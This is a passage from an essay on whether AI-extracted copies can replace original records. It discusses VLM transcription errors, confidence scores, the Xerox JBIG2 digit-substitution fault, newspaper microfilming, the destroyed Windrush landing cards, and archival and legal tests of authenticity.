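Machine readers can also erase a discrepancy that was in the original record. A cheque states its amount in both figures and words, and a difference between the two can be a sign of fraud. *CARLAR Influence* (Choi, Paul and Singh, 2026) tested two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 722 cheques whose two amounts differed. The models returned matching amounts for 4.0% to 9.7% of them, depending on the model and the set of cheques. When the researchers blacked out the figures on 124 of the cheques and left the words visible, the two models returned matching amounts for 71% and 52%.

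A match does not prove that a model copied one field into the other. But in a test on 243 cheques, including these 124, covering the words instead of the figures left the rate close to where it had been. That is hard to explain unless the model was taking the hidden number from the visible words. A bank that checks the extracted data for discrepancies would pass these cheques. The two doses on Annie Tranter's card pose the same problem, because the disagreement between them is what matters.

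### Software compared with people

The usual alternative to software is a person typing, so software's fidelity should be compared with a typist's. Griesshaber and Streb compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with student research assistants on 41 pages of the German patent registers, printed partly in Gothic type. They expected to find patents the model had invented, but many of the differences were the students' mistakes. The students had skipped entries, repeated titles and swapped digits, typing 299187 for 299178. The students then corrected their version until they could find no more errors, and Griesshaber and Streb scored the students' first version and Gemini's output against the corrected one.

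Gemini's text was closer to the corrected version on 27 pages and the students' on 13, with one tie. The model's pipeline produced a close match for 1,378 of the 1,385 patents, and the students did so for 1,358. Among matched entries, the pipeline got 99.5% of patent numbers right and the students 97.9%. The students did better on titles and names, mainly because the model failed to reproduce an old form of the letter s. Griesshaber and Streb estimate that the software was about 205 times cheaper.

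They adjusted their prompts on the same 41 pages that they used to test the model, which somewhat inflates its scores. They also report five serious errors as hallucinations, although two are omissions. In the other three, Gemini made up part of a patent's title, added four words to the end of an entry and turned "Versteinung" into "Verkoksung", the German word for coking. Five errors in 1,385 entries is a rate of 0.36%. If that rate holds for all 306,070 patents in the finished database, about 1,100 entries contain an error of this kind.

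People working with software did better still in Bangladesh. Four operators typed some pages from scratch and checked the trained model's drafts of others against the scans. Checking was about three times faster. The operators got every scored field right on 59 of 60 index pages when checking and 56 of 60 when typing. On full records, where a long passage of names and addresses had to match exactly, the counts were 37 and 14. The study is small, and Munim and colleagues scored the operators against an earlier transcription that may contain errors.

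These are strong results for software, and they weaken any argument for keeping sources that depends on people copying faithfully. The students' 299187 is as plausible as anything a model generates. But the results don't justify discarding the page. Griesshaber and Streb had to look at the scans to find out who was right, and the Bangladeshi operators had the scan on screen throughout.

### Confidence scores

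An organisation might accept some errors if its software could flag doubtful readings. VLMs generate text in small pieces called tokens and assign each one a probability, which an operator can use as a measure of confidence. Some operators instead prompt the model to state how sure it is. Either kind of score should separate right readings from wrong ones. The standard measure of this, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct reading scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

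Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested several scores on invoice fields that GPT-4o, by then an old model, had extracted with 26% of them wrong. Kumar works for a company that sells document software. His results stand here beside those for the Bengali index pages:

| Score | Material | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability on the page | Bengali index pages | 0.95 |
| Average token probability | Bengali index pages | 0.93 |
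| Probability of the first token | Bengali index pages | 0.53 |
| Average token probability | Invoice fields | 0.71 |
| Confidence stated by the model | Invoice fields | 0.69 |
| Agreement among five readings by one model | Invoice fields | 0.74 |
| Forty signals combined | Invoice fields | 0.93 |

A model's confidence in the first token is a poor guide to whether it read a plot number correctly, because the misread digit is often a later one. Munim and colleagues note that *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) found first-token confidence more informative than the average across tokens on its benchmark, so a score that works on one kind of document may fail on another.

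The lowest token probability on a page is a useful guide to errors in the land records. The Bangladeshi system sends a page to a quick check if every token has a probability of at least 0.99, and to a full review otherwise. About 53% of index pages passed, and 99.3% of those were entirely correct. The rule caught 97% of the wrong pages. On a million similar pages, it would pass about 530,000, of which some 3,700 would contain unflagged errors. The office still has a person look at the passed pages, but an organisation using the scores to avoid human checking would not. In five of the 15 test villages, fewer than 99% of the passed pages were right, and in the worst it was 96%.

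A threshold fails more badly when conditions differ from those it was set in. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) set a threshold for a small model on clean images and then applied it to degraded ones. Under glare, the share of images on which a wrong answer got through rose from 2% to 12%. A larger model let no errors through, because its scores fell as the images got worse and fewer of its answers passed.

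Stated confidence is the weakest of these tools. One model's stated confidence in that test matched its overall accuracy almost exactly, yet its AUROC was only 0.56. A model that reports 90% every time and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for picking out the errors. On the cheques, when Choi and colleagues kept only the readings for which GPT-4.1 stated at least 90% confidence, accuracy on the figures fell from 67.9% to 63.5%.

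Even a correct probability can let through errors that fall on people with rare names. In the invented example of the surname, a model that correctly weighed the pen strokes and the frequency of the names would give Turner a probability of about 87%, and a threshold of 99% would send the card to a person. If Turner were a thousand times as common as Tranter, instead of twenty times, the probability would be 99.7% and the card would pass. The score would be right, since only three such readings in a thousand would be wrong. But all three would be Tranters recorded as Turner, so a family historian looking for a Tranter would meet these errors far more often than the average suggests.

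### Comparing two readings

Running the same model again adds little, as the invoice figures show, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. A different model might make different ones. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on the observation that correct readings of an image resemble one another while wrong readings vary. The tests used 1,000 PDF pages that people had graded for accuracy. In one approach, a second model received the image and the transcription and judged the transcription's quality. In the other, the second model transcribed the page itself, and the researchers measured how far the two texts differed.

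Comparing texts sorted the pages into quality grades better than judging did, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, out of 100) of 48–51 against 36–40. Comparison was especially good at finding the worst pages, but judging was better at recognising the best pages with two of the three models tested. An F1 score of about 50 is still far too low to do without the images.

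Comparing readings from different VLMs works only if the VLMs make different errors, which depends on where the errors come from. In the Uruguayan test, different VLMs filled the unreadable patch with different words, so a comparison would have exposed the invention. But if two VLMs both change "permamentes" to "permanentes", their outputs match and the comparison misses the correction. The same applies to any reading that relies on which words and names were common in a model's training data, because these are much the same across models.

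A VLM is therefore better paired with a reader that makes different kinds of errors, and several results point to conventional OCR. In Kumar's invoice test, signals from a separate OCR service alone predicted errors slightly better (0.90) than a classifier trained on GPT-4o's internal probabilities (0.88). On the cheques, keeping only the readings to which Azure OCR gave a confidence of at least 90% raised accuracy on the figures from 92.2% to 98.6%, but it meant setting aside 42% of the cheques. Choi and colleagues did not test whether this filter also catches the falsely matching amounts. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026), a study of handwritten court records, found that people could spot and correct an older type of recogniser's errors more easily than those of a newer type. The older type's word error rate of 21% would rule it out as a replacement for the manuscripts,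 but it could still serve as a check on a more accurate reader.

Combining systems can reduce accuracy. Semnani and colleagues had Azure OCR locate the blocks of text and Gemini 2.5 Pro read each block separately, which was meant to make Gemini's task easier. On printed pages the pair scored 52.6%, far below either system alone. They also calculated that picking the best system's output for every page would score 88.9% on print and 76.3% on handwriting, more than six points above the best single system in each case, so the systems do fail on different pages. However, the researchers used the true text to pick the best output, and an archive doesn't have that text.

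Sometimes a reading can be checked against the source's own rules. German patent numbers run in sequence and each should occur once, so Griesshaber and Streb had a program flag duplicates and numbers outside a volume's range. Gemini had read patent 609 as 600 because the lower part of the 9 had barely printed. The program flagged the duplicate, and a research assistant corrected it from the scan. This check would not work for doses, which don't run in sequence.

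## Completeness: what copies change or leave out

A medical practice scanned only the fronts of a patient's letters and then shredded the paper. Every image was accurate, but the doctor's note was on the back and was lost. A copy can therefore be faithful, meaning that its contents are right, and still be incomplete. A copy is complete for a given use if it keeps every feature of the source that the use depends on.

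Archivists call these features significant properties. The term spread among people who preserve digital files, because file formats go out of use and an archive that converts a document to a new format must decide what to keep intact. Andrew Wilson's *Significant Properties Report* (2007), written for a British preservation project called InSPECT, defined them as the characteristics an archive must preserve for a file to stay usable, meaningful and accepted as evidence. The project sorted them into content, context, appearance, structure and behaviour. On Annie Tranter's card, the doses are content, the pencil is appearance, the position of the ¼ beside the ½ is structure, and the card's place in its box is context. Behaviour matters for files such as spreadsheets, whose formulas recalculate.

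Which features count depends on the use. A signature is significant on a will, and a binding may be in an old book. The same card from 1956 gives different answers to different people:

| Use of the card | Feature it depends on | Colour scan of both sides | Transcription | Extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting admissions by ward | Ward number | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Tracing a relative | Spelling of the surname | Kept | Kept if read correctly | Kept if read correctly |
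| Studying how nurses changed doses | The pencilled ¼, its position and the initials | Kept | Partly kept | Lost |
| Testing whether somebody forged the card later | Ink and paper | Lost | Lost | Lost |

A copy is complete for a given use if it keeps every feature of the source which that use needs. Discarding the source does no harm only if the copy is complete for every use that anybody will ever make of it. The hospital knows some of those uses today. New uses can add to the features needed but never remove any, so a list of significant properties drawn up now is a minimum. Requiring the copy to keep everything doesn't solve the problem, because only the card itself keeps every feature of the card.

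The OAIS reference model deals with this by having each archive name a "designated community", the group of people who should be able to understand what it holds. If the hospital names its own doctors, the list will include drugs and doses but probably not a nurse's initials. Geoffrey Yeo, an archival scholar, objected in *Nothing Is the Same as Something Else* (2010) that different users find different properties significant, so no single list can settle whether a copy is still the same record. An archive can consult the historians and families who use it now, but not the people who will come in forty years with new questions.

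Later readers sometimes need details that a copy might have left out. Royal Navy officers recorded air pressure and temperature in their logbooks to help them sail their ships. Since 2010, volunteers in a project called Old Weather have been transcribing those readings for climate researchers. If the Admiralty had kept only each ship's position and actions, which a naval historian in 1920 might have asked for, those readings would be lost. But people tend to remember examples like this one, and for every such logbook there are many records that nobody has opened for any purpose.

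### The Xerox scanner fault

In July 2013, a Xerox WorkCentre, an office scanner and copier, changed the room areas on a construction plan. The printed copy gave one room's area as about 22 square metres and that of the much larger room beside it as 14. Kriesel (2013), in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, traced the wrong numbers to the scanner. He had switched off text recognition, so the error was in the image itself, the kind of copy that organisations rely on when they discard paper.

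The machines saved their scans in JBIG2, an image format designed for black-and-white pages of text. A method called pattern matching and substitution keeps the files small:

1. The scanner turns the page into black and white dots.
2. The software cuts the image into small patches, most of them a single character.
3. It compares the patches and groups those that look alike.
4. It saves one patch for each group, with a list of the places on the page where that patch belongs.
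5. When somebody opens the file, the viewing program pastes the saved patch into each of those places.

If a page has two hundred copies of the letter "e", the software needs to store only one. Errors occur when it groups two different characters together. In a table of costs, it grouped a 6 with an 8 and used the stored 8 in place of the 6, so the 65 on the paper became an 85 in the scan. Kriesel could see the small dent that an 8 has on its left side, which showed that the character was a whole 8 from elsewhere rather than a 6 with a few stray dots. Readers noticed the error because the figures in such a table normally rise from line to line.

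Kriesel reproduced the fault with numbers in 7-point Arial. At 200 dots per inch, the minimum in Xerox's factory settings, a digit of that size is about 14 dots tall and 10 wide, or 140 dots. A 6 differs from an 8 mainly by a gap of perhaps six dots on the upper right. A rule that matched two patches when at least 95% (an invented figure) of their dots agreed would therefore treat the 6 and the 8 as the same.

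JBIG2 also has a lossless method, soft pattern matching, which groups patches in the same way but saves the difference between each patch and its representative, so the viewing program can restore every dot. Kriesel could not see Xerox's code, but he concluded that its machines did not save these differences. In the OAIS model's terms, that omission made the transformation non-reversible.

Poor scans usually have blurred or broken characters that make a reader cautious, but these errors were crisp. They were plausible, like "Turner" for "Tranter", though no language model was involved, and they went unnoticed for eight years on a range of hundreds of thousands of machines. Xerox knew that one of its compression modes, which it had named "normal", could substitute characters. It had put notices in manuals of about 300 pages and in the settings panel, where only somebody changing the compression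 would see them. The support staff whom Kriesel contacted had never heard of the problem.

Xerox first told customers that its factory settings were safe. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at the recommended compression and a higher resolution, and by 12 August Xerox had confirmed a software bug that could alter numbers in all three compression modes. It began releasing patches ten days later. Because Xerox sold through dealers, it had no central list of customers, and nobody could say how many machines had been patched.

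The software updates did not fix existing scans. In an affected file, a real 8 and an 8 that used to be a 6 refer to the same stored image patch, so no later software can tell them apart. The file's structure also doesn't show whether the scanner made any mistakes on a page. Kriesel concludes that wherever a file reuses an image patch, nobody can prove which characters were on the paper. This is true of a number standing alone, such as a dose, but less true of a misspelt word or a column of figures with a total, because the rest of the page can expose the error.

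Scanning the paper again did not reliably reveal the errors either. One scanner model, the WorkCentre 7535, made the same errors every time, so two of its scans would have matched. Another, the 7556, produced different wrong numbers on each of three runs. Only the paper could confirm the correct number. An office that had shredded it was left with the incorrect 85, and an AI model that reads such a scan perfectly will enter 85 in the database.

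According to Kriesel, Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archival purposes in March 2015. The ban goes further than his diagnosis, since he blames Xerox's encoding and not the format. There is still a practical case for the ban, because an archive that accepts JBIG2 has to find out how each sender's machine encoded its files.

The digits would have been at the top of any list of significant properties for a table of costs, so the people who relied on these scanners did not misjudge what mattered. They assumed that an image of a page keeps whatever is legible on the page, and they could test this only by comparing scans with the paper while it still existed.

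### Newspapers on microfilm

American libraries began filming their newspapers on a large scale in the middle of the twentieth century. Newsprint made from wood pulp turns yellow and brittle, and a long run of a daily paper fills many shelves. Film takes a small fraction of the space, and a library can buy a copy of another library's film. Many libraries then threw the bound volumes away or sold them. Some had already cut the volumes apart so the pages would lie flat under the camera.

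Nicholson Baker, an American novelist, attacked the practice in *Double Fold* (2001). In 1999 he had learned that the British Library was disposing of its bound American newspapers. He set up a non-profit organisation and spent much of his savings buying a large part of the collection, including a long run of Joseph Pulitzer's New York *World*. Dealers had wanted such volumes to break up and sell as single issues. Duke University took over Baker's collection in 2004.

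Black-and-white film lost the colour of the *World*'s comics and Sunday illustrations and turned many photographs into dark patches. Baker also found films with missing or unreadable pages. Big-city papers printed several editions a day, and a film might include only one. In 2005 Baker and Margaret Brentano published *The World on Sunday*, a book of the *World*'s colour pages, which they could not have made from the film.

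Baker's *Double Fold* is named after a test of brittleness in which a librarian folds the corner of a page one way and then the other, and counts how many folds the paper survives. Libraries used the results to argue that millions of volumes were close to ruin. Baker replied that readers turn pages and don't crease their corners. He took a page that failed the test and turned it hundreds of times without damage. This is a good reason to doubt that a book is unusable because its paper fails the test, but it is one man's experiment and is weak evidence of how newsprint holds up over decades of use.

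Richard Cox, a professor of archival studies, gave the longest reply to Baker in *Vandals in the Stacks?* (2002). He argued that librarians and archivists have always had to choose what to keep, because nobody can keep everything, and that Baker misunderstood their work by treating each discarded volume as a betrayal. Film also let a student in a small town borrow a reel of the *World*, whereas the bound volumes were fragile and available in only a few places.

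That last argument supports making the film, and Baker didn't object to filming itself. He wanted public money to go only to projects that kept the originals. Baker and Cox disagree about how much a newspaper's physical form is worth. A reader who wants the text of a 1905 speech loses nothing when a good film replaces the paper, but a historian of printing or comic art studies the colour itself. Cox is right that selection is unavoidable, but that doesn't mean every library should make the same selection.

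Libraries tended to discard their original newspapers because each could treat its own copy as a spare. Suppose that thirty libraries hold a run of a newspaper, and each has a 90% chance of discarding it. If they decide independently, the chance that no copy survives is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. The real risk was higher because the decisions were not independent. All the libraries could buy the same film, and most were short of space. *The Evidence in Hand* (2001), from a task force of the Council on Library and Information Resources, an American library body, accepted that libraries could not keep every original. It proposed shared repositories, in which a few libraries would keep the paper on behalf of the rest.

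Microfilm's makers needed a person at a viewer to be able to read the page. They did not plan for software, which needs more contrast and finer detail. This limits what the Library of Congress can gain by re-reading its microfilm scans with software. For some titles, there may be no paper left to scan again.

### The Windrush landing cards

In 2010, Britain's Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, destroyed a set of old arrival records without making any copy, so no scanner or extraction program was at fault. The case is relevant here because anyone replacing records must first judge what people will need later.

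About 600,000 people, known as the Windrush generation, moved to Britain from Commonwealth countries between the end of the Second World War and 1973, according to the independent *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (Williams, 2020). The Immigration Act 1971 confirmed that those who had settled by 1 January 1973 could stay, but the government gave them no document to prove it and kept no record of who they were. From 2014, new laws required landlords, banks and others to check people's immigration status, under a policy ministers called the "hostile environment". Lawful residents who couldn't produce papers lost jobs, homes and medical care. Williams counts 164 people whom the Home Office detained, removed from the country, or both.

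A former Home Office employee described the landing cards in the Guardian's *Home Office destroyed Windrush landing cards, says ex-staffer* (2018). The cards dated from the 1950s and 1960s, were stored in a basement in Croydon, and gave names, dates of arrival and sometimes the name of the ship. When staff could find no other trace of somebody's arrival, a senior officer would search them. Before an office move planned for 2010, staff warned that the cards were often the last remaining record of an arrival date. One manager called them "redundant", and when staff suggested digitising them, managers replied that there were no resources. Staff also wanted to offer the cards to public archives but were told that there was no interest.

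The Home Office confirmed that it had destroyed the slips but disputed their importance. It told the Guardian that they gave a date of entry but no reliable evidence of continuing residence or immigration status, and that keeping them might have breached data protection rules. The former employee believed the real reason was a lack of space in the new building. A spokesperson called the decision "operational" and said it was misleading to suggest that the slips would have affected people's cases (Casalicchio, 2018, *Fury over revelation that Home Office destroyed thousands of Windrush landing cards*).

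The law partly supports this defence. An applicant had to show that they were settled in Britain on 1 January 1973, and a landing card from 1963 shows only that they arrived that year. Williams describes a 72-year-old Jamaican woman who applied in 2008 for confirmation of her status. The Home Office refused her because she could not prove that she had permission to stay. It already accepted that she had arrived before 1973, which is what a landing card would have shown.

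But she needed more proof only because of how the Home Office was treating evidence. Its own 2006 instruction told staff that they could accept other reasonably persuasive evidence where documents were missing. Williams found that some staff instead demanded a document for every year of residence, which often meant more than forty documents. The correct test was whether an applicant's account was more likely than not to be true, and an arrival date is useful evidence for that, particularly beside school or tax records from later years. The arrival date also covered the period hardest to document. Staff in other departments told Williams that they could not go back more than 25 years.

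The number of cards is also in dispute, and nobody can now count them. In a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business, the Home Office stated that Britain did not require landing cards from the vast majority of citizens of independent Commonwealth countries until the 1971 Act took effect, and that immigration officers had completed very few. That is hard to reconcile with staff regularly searching a basement store for the cards of people from the Caribbean, though they could still have used a small set as a last resort in difficult cases.

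Goring, Beckford and Bowman (2020) argue in a law journal that the destruction of the cards caused the whole crisis, but Williams describes people whom officials stopped from returning to Britain in 2001 and 2005, years before the cards were destroyed. She traces the scandal to decades of immigration law and to a department in which these people's history had been "institutionally forgotten". She also shows that the Home Office could settle cases without the cards once it chose to. A taskforce set up in 2018 looked for evidence in other departments' files and applied a lower standard of proof, and by September 2019 it had given documents to 8,124 people. Keeping the cards would probably have helped some applicants between 2010 and 2018, but it would not have prevented the scandal.

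Judy Griffith may have been one of those applicants. She flew to Britain from Barbados in 1963, aged nine, and officials told her decades later that she was not on their system. Because of her disputed status, she could not visit her sick mother in 2016 or attend the funeral. Britain's National Archives holds passenger lists for ships that arrived up to 1960, so those lists would not include her. It is unknown whether a card for her ever existed.

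The managers' 2010 forecast had some basis, but it overlooked people who had come as children and assumed that the rules would stay the same. They told staff that most people on the cards were in their seventies and eighties and that most of their cases would already be resolved. Griffith, who had come as a child, was about 55 at the time. According to the former employee, requests from Caribbean-born people began to rise in about 2013, after the government had announced the hostile environment, and before long a new one was arriving every week or two. A record's past use is a reasonable guide to its future use only as long as people have to prove the same things.

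Applying data protection law requires the same forecast. The rules at the time required organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and the Home Office relied on that. They also required the data to be adequate for its purpose. *Windrush landing cards destruction* (2020), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that the Home Office may have broken this second duty by destroying evidence of people's right to live in the country. The firm knew of no public investigation by the regulator. Both duties depend on which purposes count, and in 2010 the purpose that later mattered most did not look important to the people deciding.

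### Choosing the fields

If today's AI models had been available in 2010, the Home Office could have scanned the cards and extracted each name, arrival date and ship. Storing the scans would have cost very little. An accurate extract would have been enough to answer most requests for an arrival date, and shredding the cards afterwards would have done far less harm than shredding them with no copy. This is a strong argument for extraction when the alternative is destruction.

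The extract would still have contained only what somebody asked for. To extract data with an AI model, an operator usually writes a list of fields and the model returns a value for each. Like an archivist's choice of significant properties, that list determines what is kept, but the person writing it often has one database in mind and has looked at a few dozen pages. Some of the Windrush generation travelled as children on a parent's passport. If an officer had written a child's name in the corner of the mother's card, an extract with one field for "name" would have left out the child's name.

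Information left out because the database has no column for it is harder to notice than a misreading. A blank cell makes a user wonder what should be there, whereas a missing column leaves no gap. People who type records also leave things out, but a clerk who keeps seeing pencilled notes may mention them to a supervisor. A model instructed to return six fields returns those six for every card, so every row looks complete.

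AI removes one excuse for extracting only a few fields. If a typist needs five seconds to fill in an extra field, doing so for a million cards takes nearly 1,400 hours. A model can do it for very little money. An operator can also ask for a full transcription and a note of anything on the card that fits no field. Such a note would probably have caught the ¼ on Annie Tranter's card. But the model would then choose what to mention, and it may leave out a faint tick or a change of ink that a historian would have noticed.

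Checking a sample of cards against the extract before discarding anything would find some of what the list missed. If a checker finds no writing outside the chosen fields on 300 random cards, the share of all cards with such writing is very likely below 1%. In a collection of a million cards, up to 10,000 could still have notes that are missing from the extract. Checkers can report only features they think to look for, so the sample tests today's uses much better than later ones, which may still need the scans.

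## Authenticity: what archivists and courts ask of a record

Once the hospital has shredded its cards, it can no longer check a sample of them against the extract. Anyone who uses the database has to trust that each row came from a real card and that nobody has changed it since. A record is authentic if it is what it is presented as and nobody has altered it in any way that matters. Archivists have worked on tests of authenticity for more than three centuries, and courts have developed their own.

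An authentic record need not be accurate. If the clerk wrote down the wrong birth date for Annie Tranter in 1956, the card is still an authentic hospital card. A card forged last year would be a fake even if it gave the right date.

### Charters and custody

Diplomatics is the study of how people drew up official documents and how to tell whether they are genuine. In 1675 Daniel van Papenbroeck, a Jesuit scholar, argued that many early charters of French monasteries were forgeries, which threatened the monasteries' claims to land and privileges. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine monk, replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*, which gave the subject its name. His method, which Papenbroeck accepted, was to compare the writing material, handwriting, Latin, dating formula and seal of a doubtful charter with those of undoubted charters from the same office and period.

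Some of these tests work on a good transcription. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that the Donation of Constantine was a forgery, relying mainly on its Latin. In the document a fourth-century emperor supposedly gave the pope power over the western empire, but some of its words came into use only centuries later. Software that corrects language as it transcribes, as most of the vision-language models did with "prbolem", could remove the kind of oddities Valla found. A transcription also leaves out the parchment and the seal.

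Hilary Jenkinson, of Britain's Public Record Office, put more weight on who had kept a document. In *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922), he argued that archives deserve trust because officials created them to do business, not to inform historians, and because an unbroken line of responsible custodians has kept them since. A reader who can trace a charter from the issuing office to the archive has less need to test the seal, because outsiders had no opportunity to replace the charter.

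Unbroken custody protects a record well against forgery but poorly against misreading. The hospital may have held Annie Tranter's card from 1956 until the day it shredded it, and the database ever since. Even with no gap in custody, the database could give her surname as "Turner", because the misreading happened while the hospital held the record.

### Reliability, accuracy and authenticity

From the late 1980s Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, applied diplomatics to modern records, including electronic ones. Since 1998 she has led InterPARES, an international research project on keeping electronic records authentic. Its researchers separate qualities that people often run together:

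- Reliability is a record's trustworthiness as a statement of fact. It depends on how complete the record's form is and how much control there was over making it.
- Accuracy is the correctness and precision of the data in it.
- Authenticity is its trustworthiness as a record, meaning that it is what it claims to be and is free from tampering and corruption.

InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) divides authenticity into identity and integrity. Identity covers whatever distinguishes one record from all others: who wrote it and to whom, its dates, its subject, and its "archival bond", the link to other records of the same activity. For Annie Tranter's card, the bond includes its place in the box beside other patients' cards. Integrity means that the record is complete and uncorrupted in all essential respects.

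A record can change physically and keep its integrity, as long as the message it was meant to communicate stays the same. Under the InterPARES requirements, an authentic copy of an email may contain only the text, author, addressees and date, while a copy of a map has to keep its colours. Fixity is a stricter test, because a file fails it after almost any change.

The international standard for records management, ISO 15489, lists four qualities of an authoritative record: authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. A record is authentic if someone can prove that it is what it is presented as and that its stated sender and time are correct. A reliable record gives a full and accurate account of the events it describes. A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered, and it is usable if people can find, retrieve, present and interpret it in a reasonable time. The standard treats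 accuracy as part of reliability and lists integrity separately, whereas InterPARES treats integrity as part of authenticity. This difference matters little, but usability is worth including. The Lunar Orbiter tapes were authentic but almost unusable for decades, and the hospital wants a database mainly because its cards are hard to use.

### What an AI extract is a record of

Suppose the hospital's software reads Annie Tranter's card in May 2026 and returns "Turner" and "½ grain". The hospital logs the date, the card number and the software version, and nobody edits the row. The row is an authentic record of what the software returned that day, even though it is a bad copy of the 1956 card.

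| Quality | As a record of the software's reading in 2026 | As a copy of the 1956 card |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Clear from the log | Clear only if the row keeps the card's number |
| Integrity | Intact, since nobody has edited the row | Lost, since the pencilled ¼ and the initials are missing |
| Accuracy | Correct, since the software did return "Turner" | Wrong surname, and a dose that a nurse had changed |
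| Usability | Good | Good |

People can easily confuse evidence for one column with evidence for the other. Access controls, audit trails and checksums are evidence only of what the software returned, but an organisation may present them as proof that its digital records are trustworthy.

Archivists and courts add to the confusion by presuming that a record is authentic if its creator relies on it in the ordinary course of business. InterPARES applies this presumption to electronic records that have changed since their creation, but asks for supporting evidence that nobody has corrupted them. If the hospital's doctors start working from the database, the presumption makes it an authentic record, but only of the hospital's present business. The presumption shouldn't extend to what happened on Ward 6 in 1956, because the staff of that time never saw the database.

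InterPARES has been studying AI since 2021 in a phase called InterPARES Trust AI, which has 101 partner organisations in 42 countries. Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, explains that vocabulary was part of the difficulty. To archivists, data are the smallest meaningful units inside a record, but to AI specialists, data are organised information of any size, whether or not they are facts. Extraction turns records into data in the second sense, and a reader can't tell from the word "data" that anything has been lost.

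The project's main practical proposal is to keep "paradata", information about the procedures and tools that produced a record and the people who used them. For an AI system, this includes the model and its version, test results, logs and the supplier's documentation, along with the organisation's own policies and staff training. Duranti presents paradata as a way to hold archives to account for their use of AI and to support the authenticity of what it produces. She also points out that existing legal frameworks do not treat an AI system as the author of its output. The hospital is therefore the author of the row that names "Turner" and has to answer for it.

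Paradata would help a historian a good deal. If a log showed that the hospital used a model with a known weakness in surnames, she would have reason to distrust all the surnames, but she could not tell from the log which patients recorded as Turner were really named Tranter.

### Certified scans, corrected text and stray fields

InterPARES distinguishes kinds of copy by how much they reproduce. A copy in the form of the original is identical to it but made later. An imitative copy has the same content and form, but a reader can always tell it from the original. A simple copy has only the content. On these definitions, the colour scan of Annie Tranter's card is an imitative copy and a full transcription is a simple copy. The extract is not even a simple copy, because it leaves out some of the content.

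Any of these copies counts as authentic if the official preserver, the body responsible for keeping the records, attests that it is. The preserver must first be able to show that it kept unbroken custody, that copying left the content and any required annotations unchanged, and that it documented the process. Users then presume that the copy matches the record until somebody proves otherwise. This rule is sensible while the archive still has the record. If the archive has destroyed it, proof that the copy is wrong will rarely exist, so the presumption can rarely be overturned.

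According to its *Digital cataloguing practices*, Britain's National Archives accepts certified scans as the official record in place of paper, which the owner generally destroys after five years or deposits elsewhere. The same guidance places the evidence of authenticity in the information that accompanies each file, because the image itself cannot supply it. But an officer could have certified a scan from one of the faulty Xerox machines in good faith, with complete paperwork, even though a 65 on the page had become an 85. A certificate is only as reliable as the comparison between the scan and the original. It also covers only the time of signing, because authentication verifies what a record is at one point in time and "does not establish authenticity over time", according to *The Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records*.

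Correcting a transcription can make it more useful but less authentic. Suppose a reviewer sees the pencilled ¼ and changes the dose in the text from ½ to ¼. A doctor in 1956 would have wanted that version, but it is no longer an accurate copy, because the card shows both doses. Under the InterPARES requirements, a preserver who knows that a copy departs from the record must document the departure and make the note readily accessible to users. The hospital could keep "½, altered in pencil to ¼" in one field and "¼" in another, and label the second as an interpretation. The rule cannot cover a departure that nobody noticed, such as a misspelling that a model corrected without flagging it.

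The worst case is a field with no link to its source, such as a spreadsheet cell containing "½ grain" after somebody has deleted the column of card numbers. The value may be accurate, but nobody can say whose dose it was, who prescribed it or when, so it has no identity and its integrity can't be assessed. A historian could not check it against the ward's drug book because she would not know which entry to look up. For this reason InterPARES asks for the identifying facts to be "inextricably linked to every record", though it lets organisations choose how to link them.

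AI might repair some broken links between records. *Artificial intelligence at the service of digital archives* (Allegrezza, 2025) reports on an InterPARES Trust AI study of how AI could identify or rebuild the groups to which digital records once belonged. An archive with millions of unsorted files may have no better option. But InterPARES holds that the archival bond forms when an office makes or receives a record and files it. A link that software infers decades later is a hypothesis about that bond, so users need to be able to distinguish inferred links from original ones.

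### Records as representations

Geoffrey Yeo doubts that one idea of trustworthiness can define a record. The archive authority of New South Wales had described records as "more than data, facts or information. They are evidence." In *Concepts of Record (1)*, Yeo (2007) points out that many things are evidence without being records, such as a blood-stained weapon or smoke from a fire. He prefers to treat evidence and information as two of the many things records offer their users, and characterises records as persistent representations of activities.

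On this view, the hospital card is itself a representation, made by a clerk who chose what to write down, and so are the scan and the extract. The argument undermines any claim that the original is the truth and every copy departs from it.

InterPARES is closer to this position than it first appears, because its test of integrity also refers to purpose. A record is essentially complete if the message it was "meant to communicate in order to achieve its purpose" is unaltered. But InterPARES means the purpose of the record when it was made, while Yeo means whatever its users want it for. The card's purpose in 1956 was to tell the ward staff what to give Annie Tranter at night, so by the InterPARES test the ¼ is the most important mark on the card, although it is irrelevant to somebody counting admissions.

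The stray "½ grain" fails both tests. A representation has to represent something, and users can't judge how well it serves them unless they know what it represents.

### American rules on originals and copies

Courts have an advantage over archives because an opposing party has a strong motive to find fault with a copy. English and American judges traditionally insisted on the original when a party wanted to prove what a document said, a requirement lawyers call the best evidence rule. They did so because clerks made mistakes when copying by hand, and because a party who offered a copy while holding the original might have something to hide. The modern version for US federal courts is in Rules 1001 to 1008 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, five of which matter most here. The last column of the table applies them to a hypothetical case in which an American court has to decide what Annie Tranter's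 card says.

| Rule | What it provides | Where the hospital's material falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1001 | An original is the document itself. For electronic information, it is any readable output that accurately reflects the information. A duplicate is a copy from a process that accurately reproduces the original. | The card is an original and the scan a duplicate. A printout of the database is an original of the database. |
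| 1002 | A party who wants to prove what a document says must produce the original, unless another rule or a federal statute provides otherwise. | The hospital must produce the card. |
| 1003 | A duplicate will do, unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the duplicate would be unfair. | The scan will usually do. |
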